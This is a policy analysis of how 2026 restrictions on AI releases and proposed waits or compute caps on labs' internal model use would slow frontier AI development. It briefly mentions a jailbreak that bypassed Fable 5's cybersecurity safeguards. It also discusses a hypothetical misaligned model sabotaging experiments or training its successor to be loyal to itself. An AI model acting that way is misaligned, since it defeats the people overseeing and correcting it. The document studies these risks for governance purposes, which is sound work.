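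It is doubtful that the law reaches that far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country. The rules also control the release of technology, and a customer who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers (distillation). One company challenged the order in court on 23 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether his department had held other models to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the requirement. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that there had been no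 interagency review and that the law required none.

These doubts matter for the pace of development because other labs could not tell from the order which model the government might stop next. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it did not say that training would halt too.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, though Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*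 (2026) also maintains that the technique had exposed no unusual capability, because every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7.

There is little sign that the suspension slowed Anthropic's development of new models. Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, next to the notice of Fable 5's return. Fable 5.1 followed, and then Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first when run at its highest setting, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its price as a fifth below Fable 5.1's. But outsiders don't know Anthropic's planned release dates for these models, so they can't rule out a delay of a week or two.

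The order could have slowed research directly because it covered Anthropic's staff. Employees who were neither citizens nor lawful residents lost access to the company's two best models for their own work. Anthropic hasn't said how many researchers this affected or how much they relied on the models. If it affected half of them and made each 30% less productive, research labour would fall by 15%, and by Greenblatt's formula software progress would slow by about 9%. Over 18 days, the lab would lose roughly a day and a half of progress. This probably overstates the loss, since the models had been on sale for only three days and Opus 4.8 remained available for research.

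Moving the chips that had served Fable 5 to research would have had the opposite effect, but Anthropic hasn't said where they went. If the suspension removed a fifth of customer usage and all the freed chips went to research, the same formula gives a gain of half a day to a day and a half, depending on how the lab divides its compute. The real gain was probably smaller, because many customers would have switched to Opus 4.8, which also needs chips to serve.

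Serving Fable 5 after its return may have had a larger effect. Anthropic at first planned to include the model in subscriptions for only a week and then charge for it separately. On 20 July it made Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive subscriptions. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes the original plan to a shortage of compute and the change to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's new model. Willison wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back training to serve the extra demand. If it did, a longer suspension would have left more chips for training.

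Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption but gave no figure for lost revenue in either of its statements. When the order came, the company had already filed confidentially to go public earlier in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Fortune (2026). It still went public in November.

The work on safeguards may slow Anthropic's progress for longer than the suspension did. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. After the suspension, it promised the government early access to important new models, technical staff to work beside government testers, dedicated teams for joint research and a "significant compute allocation". It is also setting up a team to watch around the clock for reports of jailbreaks, which are techniques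 that bypass safeguards. If all this took 2% of Anthropic's research labour, the company would lose about four days of software progress a year. Within a few months, that would exceed the direct loss from the suspension, although Anthropic could avoid much of it by hiring.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a framework for labs to voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, but the framework did not exist yet.

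OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. About 20 partners got access, and chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department then cleared the model for wide release, Stan (2026) reported on 8 July in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

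This restriction was not legally binding. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market, so OpenAI probably didn't feel entirely free to refuse. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step towards broader availability.

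The government's request may have delayed the general release by less than 13 days, because OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work and might have wanted some of that time anyway. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman described the company's discussions with officials as collaborative and said it had changed many things after them.

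The preview probably had little effect on OpenAI's research. Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath AI, wrote on the day of the general release that he had been testing GPT-5.6 for months. OpenAI must have had some version of the model for at least as long, and nothing in the government's request stopped its researchers from using it. The company was also already training successors. When it halted reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face, less than two weeks after the general release, the halt covered its latest models intended for release.

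That halt and the second one in September make it almost impossible to tell how the preview affected the next model, because they stopped work on new models directly and for longer. If OpenAI's next release came late, the training pauses would be a far more likely cause than 13 days of restricted sales.

OpenAI did disclose the compute it used for one part of making the model safe to release, automated searches for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. These searches took more than 700,000 A100-hours, equivalent to about 230,000 hours on an H100, a newer Nvidia chip with about three times the peak speed. DeepSeek-V3's final training run used about twelve times as much compute. At an assumed price of $2 per H100-hour, the searches would have cost around half a million dollars, a trivial part of OpenAI's compute budget. They took place before the preview, so OpenAI would have paid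 for most of them without any government request.

### Anthropic's own pause on releases

Anthropic imposed the newest restriction on itself. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the pause among several voluntary safety practices. No law requires it, and Anthropic can end it whenever it judges the filters good enough.

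Customers lose nothing at first, because the pause leaves existing models on sale, including Fable 5.2, which was only three weeks old. They are affected only once the next model would otherwise have been ready. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, so a pause of two or three months might hold back one model or none.

It could last longer if better filters prove hard to build. For example, the classifier that Anthropic trained in June closed one loophole but refused more harmless requests. To make filters stricter while refusing fewer harmless requests, a company has to make them more accurate, which may take many more researchers. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, but he does not say how much.

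By early December the pause was less than a week old, too recent to show any effect on development. Later evidence will also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic announced the pause together with the six-week delay to pre-training and a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Of the three, the release pause is the least likely to slow research, because the lab still has the new model.

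### Would a slowdown have been visible?

The two government restrictions, in June and July, each lasted less than three weeks, which was too short to show much. Outsiders could perhaps notice if a model arrived a month later than expected. Even with the pessimistic assumptions about Anthropic's staff, a 9% slowdown would have to last nearly a year to cause a delay that long.

Because Anthropic was growing rapidly, it could also have lost some progress in June and still appeared to be advancing faster than ever by October. At its recent growth rate, its spending on compute rises by about 7% every 18 days, and METR found that it was improving its models unusually fast in the months after the suspension.

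Any effect of lost revenue would appear later still, because revenue lost in June 2026 would mostly affect a company's compute in 2027 or afterwards. The good results in November are consistent with either no effect or a delayed one. They are evidence against a large immediate effect, but nobody had much reason to expect that from a rule that left the labs' models and chips in place.

Researchers have measured how an earlier suspension affected users, though not how it affected development. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data because it saw no legal basis for using the data in training and found no check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check and giving users more control over their data. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*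 (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the coding output of more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, indicated that many Italians had got around the block. They could do so easily because ChatGPT still worked in other countries, whereas Anthropic withdrew its models everywhere in June 2026.

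## What if the rule also covers a lab's own use of its models?

The release restrictions of 2026 left almost all of the labs' researchers free to work with the newest models. A rule on internal deployment would end that access. Although it would restrict the use of a finished model, its effect would be closer to that of a training-targeted rule than to that of a deployment-targeted one, because a lab that has to do its research with an older model takes longer to build the next one.

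In Greenblatt's formula, the rule affects the labour term. If a new model would make a lab's research staff 50% more productive than the current model does, then while the rule keeps the new model out of research, software progress runs at about 80% of the speed it could have reached (1 / 1.5^0.55 ≈ 0.80).

### External use, internal use or both

| What the rule restricts | What customers can use | What the lab's researchers can use | Direct effect on the next model |
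|---|---|---|---|
| External use only | Older models | The new model | None, or a slight speedup from freed chips |
| Internal use only | The new model | Older models | Delay |
| Both (a "uniform" rule) | Older models | Older models | Delay |

A release licence normally restricts only external use. An internal-only rule restricts only the lab's own use, so the lab can keep earning money from its newest model. Today a lab usually has a new model well before its customers do, but under an internal-only rule the public could be using a model that the lab's researchers can't yet use for their work. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond to new capabilities. A uniform rule, which restricts both kinds of use, slows research in the same way and also costs the lab revenue.

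An internal-only rule has to cover other companies' models too, or two labs could each do research with the other's newest model. The AI Futures Project's version avoids this by barring the use of any AI trained within the past nine months for AI research, whoever built it. Together, Anthropic's pause on releases and its 14-day wait amount to a brief uniform restriction.

### The proposed waiting periods

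Amodei proposes the 14-day wait as a small version of something he wants in law. His concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Labs have done mild forms of this for years, such as having models write code that filters data. In the extreme form, a model would build its successor, which would build its own, with no human involved or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI", thinks it may soon be possible, and says no company should do it.

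The law Amodei suggests would stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

Anthropic's commitment bars using a new model for research aimed at making future models more capable, but only if the new model advances the frontier. That wording would let staff use such a model from the first day for safety research or to build products.

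The effect of such a rule could depend heavily on its details. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together or during long tasks, take longer to find in more capable models.

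The developer could keep training the model during the wait. If the rule stopped training as well, developers would submit fewer versions for testing, and algorithmic improvements would pile up unused.

Any rule of this kind also has to define what counts as a new model. If each version were compared only with the one before it, a lab could avoid the wait by making many small improvements. annawang would instead compare each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains would eventually add up to a model the rule covers. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could refer to either comparison.

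### How long would the delay be?

Two sets of estimates are available, both based on the AI Futures Project's modelling. Lifland estimates the delay to the superhuman AI researcher and to top-expert-dominating AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
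|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumes the lab keeps to it throughout takeoff.

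A 60-day wait could cause a delay of 126 days because the lab has to wait again for each new model. Suppose each model doubles the speed of research, and a lab needs eight months to build the next model with its current one. Without a rule, successive models take 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 months. Now suppose the lab must keep each new model out of research for two months, and uses the best model it is allowed to use in the meantime.

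| Model | Finished without a rule | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| Fifth | Month 15.5 | Month 19 | 3.5 months |

After finishing the first model, the lab works at the old speed for two months. With the new model it could have done the same work in one month, so it loses a month. It loses another month on each of the next two models, so by the fourth the total delay is three months, longer than the two-month wait.

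The delay is still modest because the lab keeps doing research during each wait with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock explain their results the same way. If the lab did nothing while it waited, the fifth model would arrive eight months late instead of three and a half.

A rough formula gives the delay when improvements arrive in many small steps:

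delay ≈ L × ln(v₁ / v₀)

L is the length of the wait, and v₀ and v₁ are the speeds of research at the start and end of the period, counting only the increase that comes from better AI. If AI raises the speed of research by 1% a day, a lab whose models are 14 days behind works about 14% slower than it could. Adding up these losses over the whole period gives the formula.

In Gan's takeoff model, for example, research productivity rises tenfold. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the formula gives a delay of about 32 days for a 14-day wait and 138 days for a 60-day wait. These figures are close to Gould and Bostock's 37 and 126 days, but the match is partly coincidental, since Gan's tenfold rise ends at top-expert-dominating AI and their estimate extends to superintelligence.

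The formula overstates the effect of long waits. A long wait slows the lab's progress in improving its models, so the older model it has to use is less far behind the new one. This is probably why, in Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait causes only 3.4 times as much delay as a 14-day wait, even though it is 4.3 times as long.

If a rule exempts small improvements, the delay also shrinks. A lab that got half of its AI-driven speedup from exempt improvements would lose only about half as much time.

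If AI doesn't speed up research at all, v₁ equals v₀ and the wait causes no delay. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because the rule has its largest effect when takeoff is fast and therefore more dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to cause little delay.

A freeze on the capability of models used for research would cause much more delay. If a regulator limited the lab in the example to its first model for research, every later model would take four months. The fifth would arrive in month 24, eight and a half months late, and the delay would keep growing.

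### Are the proposed waits long enough?

Amodei's September essay argued for gaining an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much. If the delay stayed at about twice the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months, and probably more, because longer waits bring diminishing returns. The nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 is closer to what Amodei's goal requires than a wait of 60 to 90 days.

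The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude will take AI past the point where Anthropic can stop it, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He grants for the sake of argument that no progress happens during the waits, and says the real number of generations may be far lower than six. The modelled delays for a 14-day wait are less than half of his 84 days.

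Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, and he wants Anthropic to stop even if its competitors don't.

Lifland accepts 60 to 90 days as a good first step but recommends a longer period. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an agreement with China. He still calls the 14-day experiment non-negligible, partly because it gives a company practice at following such a rule.

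A wait also gives testers time to examine a model before it takes part in research, a benefit these figures don't include. A misaligned model doing research could sabotage experiments or train its successor to share its goals. If 60 days is long enough to find such problems, the wait could be worthwhile even if it moved the milestones very little.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The effect of any rule on internal use depends on how much AI speeds up research. The best public evidence of this speedup is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing data on models, staffing and training compute, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for the work except free use of Anthropic's models.

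METR compared the year since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This fits METR's overall estimate of about twice the previous pace, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR gets a lower figure of 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

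METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Progress crosses it when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic says in its registration statement that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early-warning threshold,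 but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Tadepalli gives AI less of the credit, arguing that a company whose researchers become twice as productive has good reason to double their research compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because Anthropic could have expanded its experiments without its training runs growing any faster.

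In Greenblatt's formula, if labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra research compute. The remaining 20% comes from other causes.

The weak point in Tadepalli's argument is the assumption that Anthropic could expand its research compute in proportion. Chips are scarce, and a lab that wants more for research may have to take them from paying customers. If the cost of additional research compute doubled every time the lab doubled the amount it used, the lab would expand less, and AI's share of the acceleration would be about 62% by the same formula.

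METR and Tadepalli may also be answering slightly different questions. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is the original cause of the whole effect. But a government choosing between a rule on AI use and a rule on compute needs to know what each rule would change if the other input stayed the same.

### What each view implies for waits and caps

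The two accounts lead to different estimates of what each rule would have done over the past year. The table assumes that Anthropic's pace doubled and splits the doubling between the causes in proportion on a log scale. The first column uses METR's figure for AI's direct effect and assumes that extra research compute contributed nothing.

| | AI directly caused 80% | AI caused 44%, extra research compute 36% |
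|---|---|---|
| Speedup from AI itself | 1.74 times | 1.36 times |
| Speedup from extra research compute | None | 1.28 times |
| Delay if a 60-day wait had applied throughout | About 33 days | About 18 days |
| Pace if the lab had not been allowed the extra research compute | 2 times the old pace | 1.56 times the old pace |

A waiting period would have delayed Anthropic nearly twice as long if METR is right about AI's direct effect as it would if Tadepalli is right. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would have removed a good part of the acceleration. These effects are all small because the table covers only the acceleration so far. Both rules would matter more if AI's contribution kept growing.

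Tadepalli's argument also implies that a cap becomes more useful as AI improves. Suppose AI made researchers ten times as productive. Software progress would be ten times as fast if the lab also increased its research compute tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55) if a cap held that compute constant. A wait would leave the lab free to expand its compute. However, no lab could quickly find ten times as many chips for research, so scarcity would partly limit research compute even without a cap.

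Caps also cover AI's own contribution, since AI research agents count towards the 15% limit. But the lab could still use its newest model for those agents.

### Blocking internal use or capping compute

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute away from research. He mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessment, in which a lab may not use a model internally if it appears too dangerous. According to Lifland, Amodei also thinks it is more promising to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety improvements than to cap research compute.

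An example from the AI Futures Project's August proposals supports this view. Suppose a lab catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. The lab should stop using that model until it has good safeguards. A cap on research compute would still let the lab use the model on fewer chips. A fixed waiting period might not help either, if the lab found the problem only after the wait had ended.

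Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean compare caps with waiting periods and freezes as separate policies, without a system of risk assessment around them. They think caps are about as good or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. A cap slows research immediately, while the advantages of a wait or a freeze are structural and take longer to appear. They consider the two approaches close enough that if one proves much easier to pass, advocates should push for it.

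Politics aside, they would combine the cap and the wait. The five-model example suggests that the effects roughly add up. If a cap halved the speed of research throughout, the fifth model would arrive in month 31 instead of month 15.5. Adding a two-month wait would delay it by four more months, about the same as without the cap. The cap causes most of the delay, which is consistent with published estimates of about a year for the 15% cap and 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

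Much of the disagreement with Hubinger is about whether a regulator can judge risk. The AI Futures Project's own best guess was that an ideal system would use risk-based limits, but it warned that labs would press assessors to call their models safe, and that a hostile government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. A cap on compute or a minimum age for models gives officials much less discretion. By November, the group was arguing against pacing based on safety cases, in which a lab has to show that a model is safe enough, as the right approach for now.

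Both a cap and a wait need someone to decide what counts as capabilities research. Under a wait, auditors would have to review a new model's work and decide, for example, whether fixing a bug in software that serves customers also helped the next training run. Larsen and Dean think auditors could also use the logs they propose for a cap to verify a wait. The logs would record which research jobs a model had launched, so an auditor could look for experiments started by a model still in its waiting period.

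## How much would lost revenue and investment slow the next models?

A rule that leaves a lab free to use its own models can still slow the lab by costing it money. Customers spend less, investors expect lower returns, and the lab signs smaller contracts for chips. Its research compute then grows more slowly, which delays its next models. Savings, long contracts or patient investors can weaken this effect at every step.

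### Who pays for research?

Until recently, investors covered most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It spent $34 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Epoch AI cites a December 2025 projection in which Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year, before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion.

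Anthropic's customers now cover almost all of its costs. In the first half of 2026, it had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash loss from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Second-quarter revenue reached $11.6 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, from a news site with AI-assisted staff, puts operating income for that quarter at about $974 million, the first operating profit in the filing.

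| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (projection) | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |

Customers also pay for Anthropic's research. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, at most $2.4 billion (27%) went to serving paying customers. At least $6.5 billion went to research, free users and internal use. After the cost of serving customers, Anthropic had $13.9 billion of revenue left, about twice what it spent on that other compute. The rest went to staff and other costs.

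This dependence on customers is new. In 2023 Anthropic earned $41 million and spent $433 million on compute, so a ban on sales would have cost it less than a tenth of its compute budget. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was 1.8 times its compute spending.

Anthropic's revenue grew again in the third quarter, to $17 billion, but it had a net loss of $23.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs, but those were nearly $10 billion that quarter, much less than revenue, so further revaluations are a more likely cause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%.

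OpenAI still needs investors more than Anthropic does, but it expects to need them less over time. Its July presentation to investors projected $856 billion of future compute spending, up from $600 billion in February, and $278 billion of cash burn (Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If the compute and cash burn projections cover the same period, OpenAI expects its customers to pay for at least two thirds of its compute.

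### Savings and long contracts

Anthropic could keep expanding for some time even with much lower sales. It has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. Its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion more (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute, and that spending has been growing fourfold annually. If it lost every customer tomorrow, its cash could cover compute spending at that growth rate for about a year and a half, leaving aside staff and other costs.

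Much of the compute is also under contract. According to Forlini, Anthropic's October prospectus listed commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion. Deals worth $417 billion begin in 2026 or 2027 and last one to twenty years, and the rest are for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. A week later, an amended filing gave a total of more than $895 billion, most of it for infrastructure. Anthropic expects to incur about $448 billion of this before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion through 2030.

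Some of these commitments are flexible. The Culled Criterion counts about $637 billion in agreements that carry dollar figures. Of that, $431 billion is minimum spending or rent, and the other $206 billion is "up to" amounts or payable on delivery. If this is right, Anthropic could cut about a third of the total without breaking a contract.

In the first year or two after a restriction, these contracts protect a lab's research because the chips arrive regardless of sales. After that, they become a financial risk. Anthropic charges mostly by usage, and many of its customers have made no long-term commitment. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports its finance chief as saying that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to very different results one to two years later. The article adds that a company that buys too much capacity could go out of business.

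Lost revenue may have a small effect up to some point and then a large one. A lab with fixed payments would first use up its cash, then give up optional capacity and cut staff, and finally default. Its chips would still exist even if it went bankrupt. Other companies own much of the hardware that Anthropic uses, for example, and could rent it to a rival.

### From lost sales to fewer chips

A restriction that withdraws a product, as the suspension of Fable 5 did, affects sales within days, but a licence that holds back only new models affects them much more slowly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential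 customers haven't adopted them yet. A release licence would therefore probably slow revenue growth without making revenue fall.

Investors can react within months. In October, OpenAI tried to reassure investors with a revenue target (Rao's *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (2026)). At the end of November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). By December it had cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, according to Radar Digital, in a year when it expects to burn $45 billion.

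This is the clearest recent sign that capital follows revenue, but there are other possible explanations, such as Anthropic's listing, which had just taken $81.3 billion from investors who might otherwise have bought OpenAI's shares. Anthropic's own case is evidence against that link, since investors paid a record sum five months after the government forced the company to withdraw its two best models.

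A release licence could also delay investment by delaying evidence of a model's returns. Epoch AI argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They would rather pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see the returns from deploying the resulting model, and then decide about the next step. If a licence delays deployment by six months, it may delay that decision by as much. Epoch AI concedes that better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before deployment. Private trials with a few customers, like OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, could also help.

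Turning money into chips takes longest. Epoch AI's estimates of the lead time depend on the size of the investment.

| What the lab needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
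| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the delay between investing in chips and having them available. Frontier labs now invest tens of billions of dollars at a time, so a decision not to invest in December 2026 would mostly reduce the chips available in 2029. Some decisions take effect sooner. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. A lab that can rent finished data centres doesn't have to wait for new ones, but if it runs short of money, it may lose them to another bidder just as quickly.

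If the model by Whitfill and colleagues is right, capability growth would slow within months of research compute starting to grow more slowly. Labs could delay that slowdown by giving training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that this could let them keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two.

The main dispute is over whether labs are short of money or of chips. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If so, a lab that lost a little revenue would still buy every chip its suppliers could deliver. The Information, in an article about a panel of cloud-company executives, argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of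 data-centre capacity can cost up to $50 billion, and calculates that meeting demand until 2030 could take almost $7 trillion. The executives' companies need to raise a lot of this money, so they face the shortage of capital more directly than Anthropic does.

The supply of chips will probably slow the labs whatever happens to their revenue. The computing power of AI chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), while Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The two labs outpaced the chip supply by taking a larger share of the world's compute, which they can't do forever. A restriction that reduced a lab's growth from threefold to 2.5-fold might only bring that slowdown forward.

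Lost sales are therefore likely to take at least two years to delay a milestone. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If they are right, revenue lost after an incident today would hardly affect when that milestone arrives. The effect would be larger if the milestone were otherwise due in 2032.

### How large would the loss have to be?

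By the proportional relation between compute and time horizon described earlier, a lab whose compute grows by a factor of *a* a year makes progress in proportion to ln(*a*). If a rule reduces the factor to *b*, a milestone T years away moves to:

T × ln(*a*) / ln(*b*)

Suppose compute grows threefold a year and the milestone is two years away. If growth fell to twofold immediately, reaching the milestone would take 2 × 1.099 / 0.693, or about 3.2 years, a delay of 1.2 years. If growth fell after one year, the remaining year of progress would take about 1.6 years, a delay of about seven months. If it fell after two years, there would be no delay. The delay could also be smaller if AI labour can substitute for chips.

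For a lab's compute to double each year instead of tripling, its spending on compute must be a third lower than planned in the first year (2 times the starting level instead of 3) and 56% lower in the second (4 times instead of 9), if chip prices stay constant. The revenue loss that would cause this depends on the lab's investors.

| What investors do | Revenue loss needed in the first year | Revenue loss needed in the second year |
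|---|---|---|
| Reduce their funding in proportion to revenue | 33% | 56% |
| Ignore the loss, and customers pay 96% of costs (Anthropic, early 2026) | 35% | 58% |
| Ignore the loss, and customers pay 38% of costs (OpenAI, 2025) | 87% | More than all of it |
| Replace every lost dollar | No loss is large enough | No loss is large enough |

The table spreads each loss evenly over everything the lab pays for, but a lab might not do that. If it cut only research compute, a smaller loss would have the same effect. In the third quarter of 2026, a 17% loss would have cost Anthropic $2.9 billion in revenue and saved it about half a billion in the cost of serving customers. The remaining $2.4 billion is a third of what it spent on compute for purposes other than serving paying customers. In the second year, the loss would have to be about 28%. A lab would be more likely to protect research, because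 it needs better models to win customers back.

These losses are measured against what the lab would otherwise have earned. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so its sales could fall 35% short of expectations and still rise a lot. A total ban on sales or a long withdrawal of the best models could cause a loss that large, but an identity check that drove away 5% of customers couldn't.

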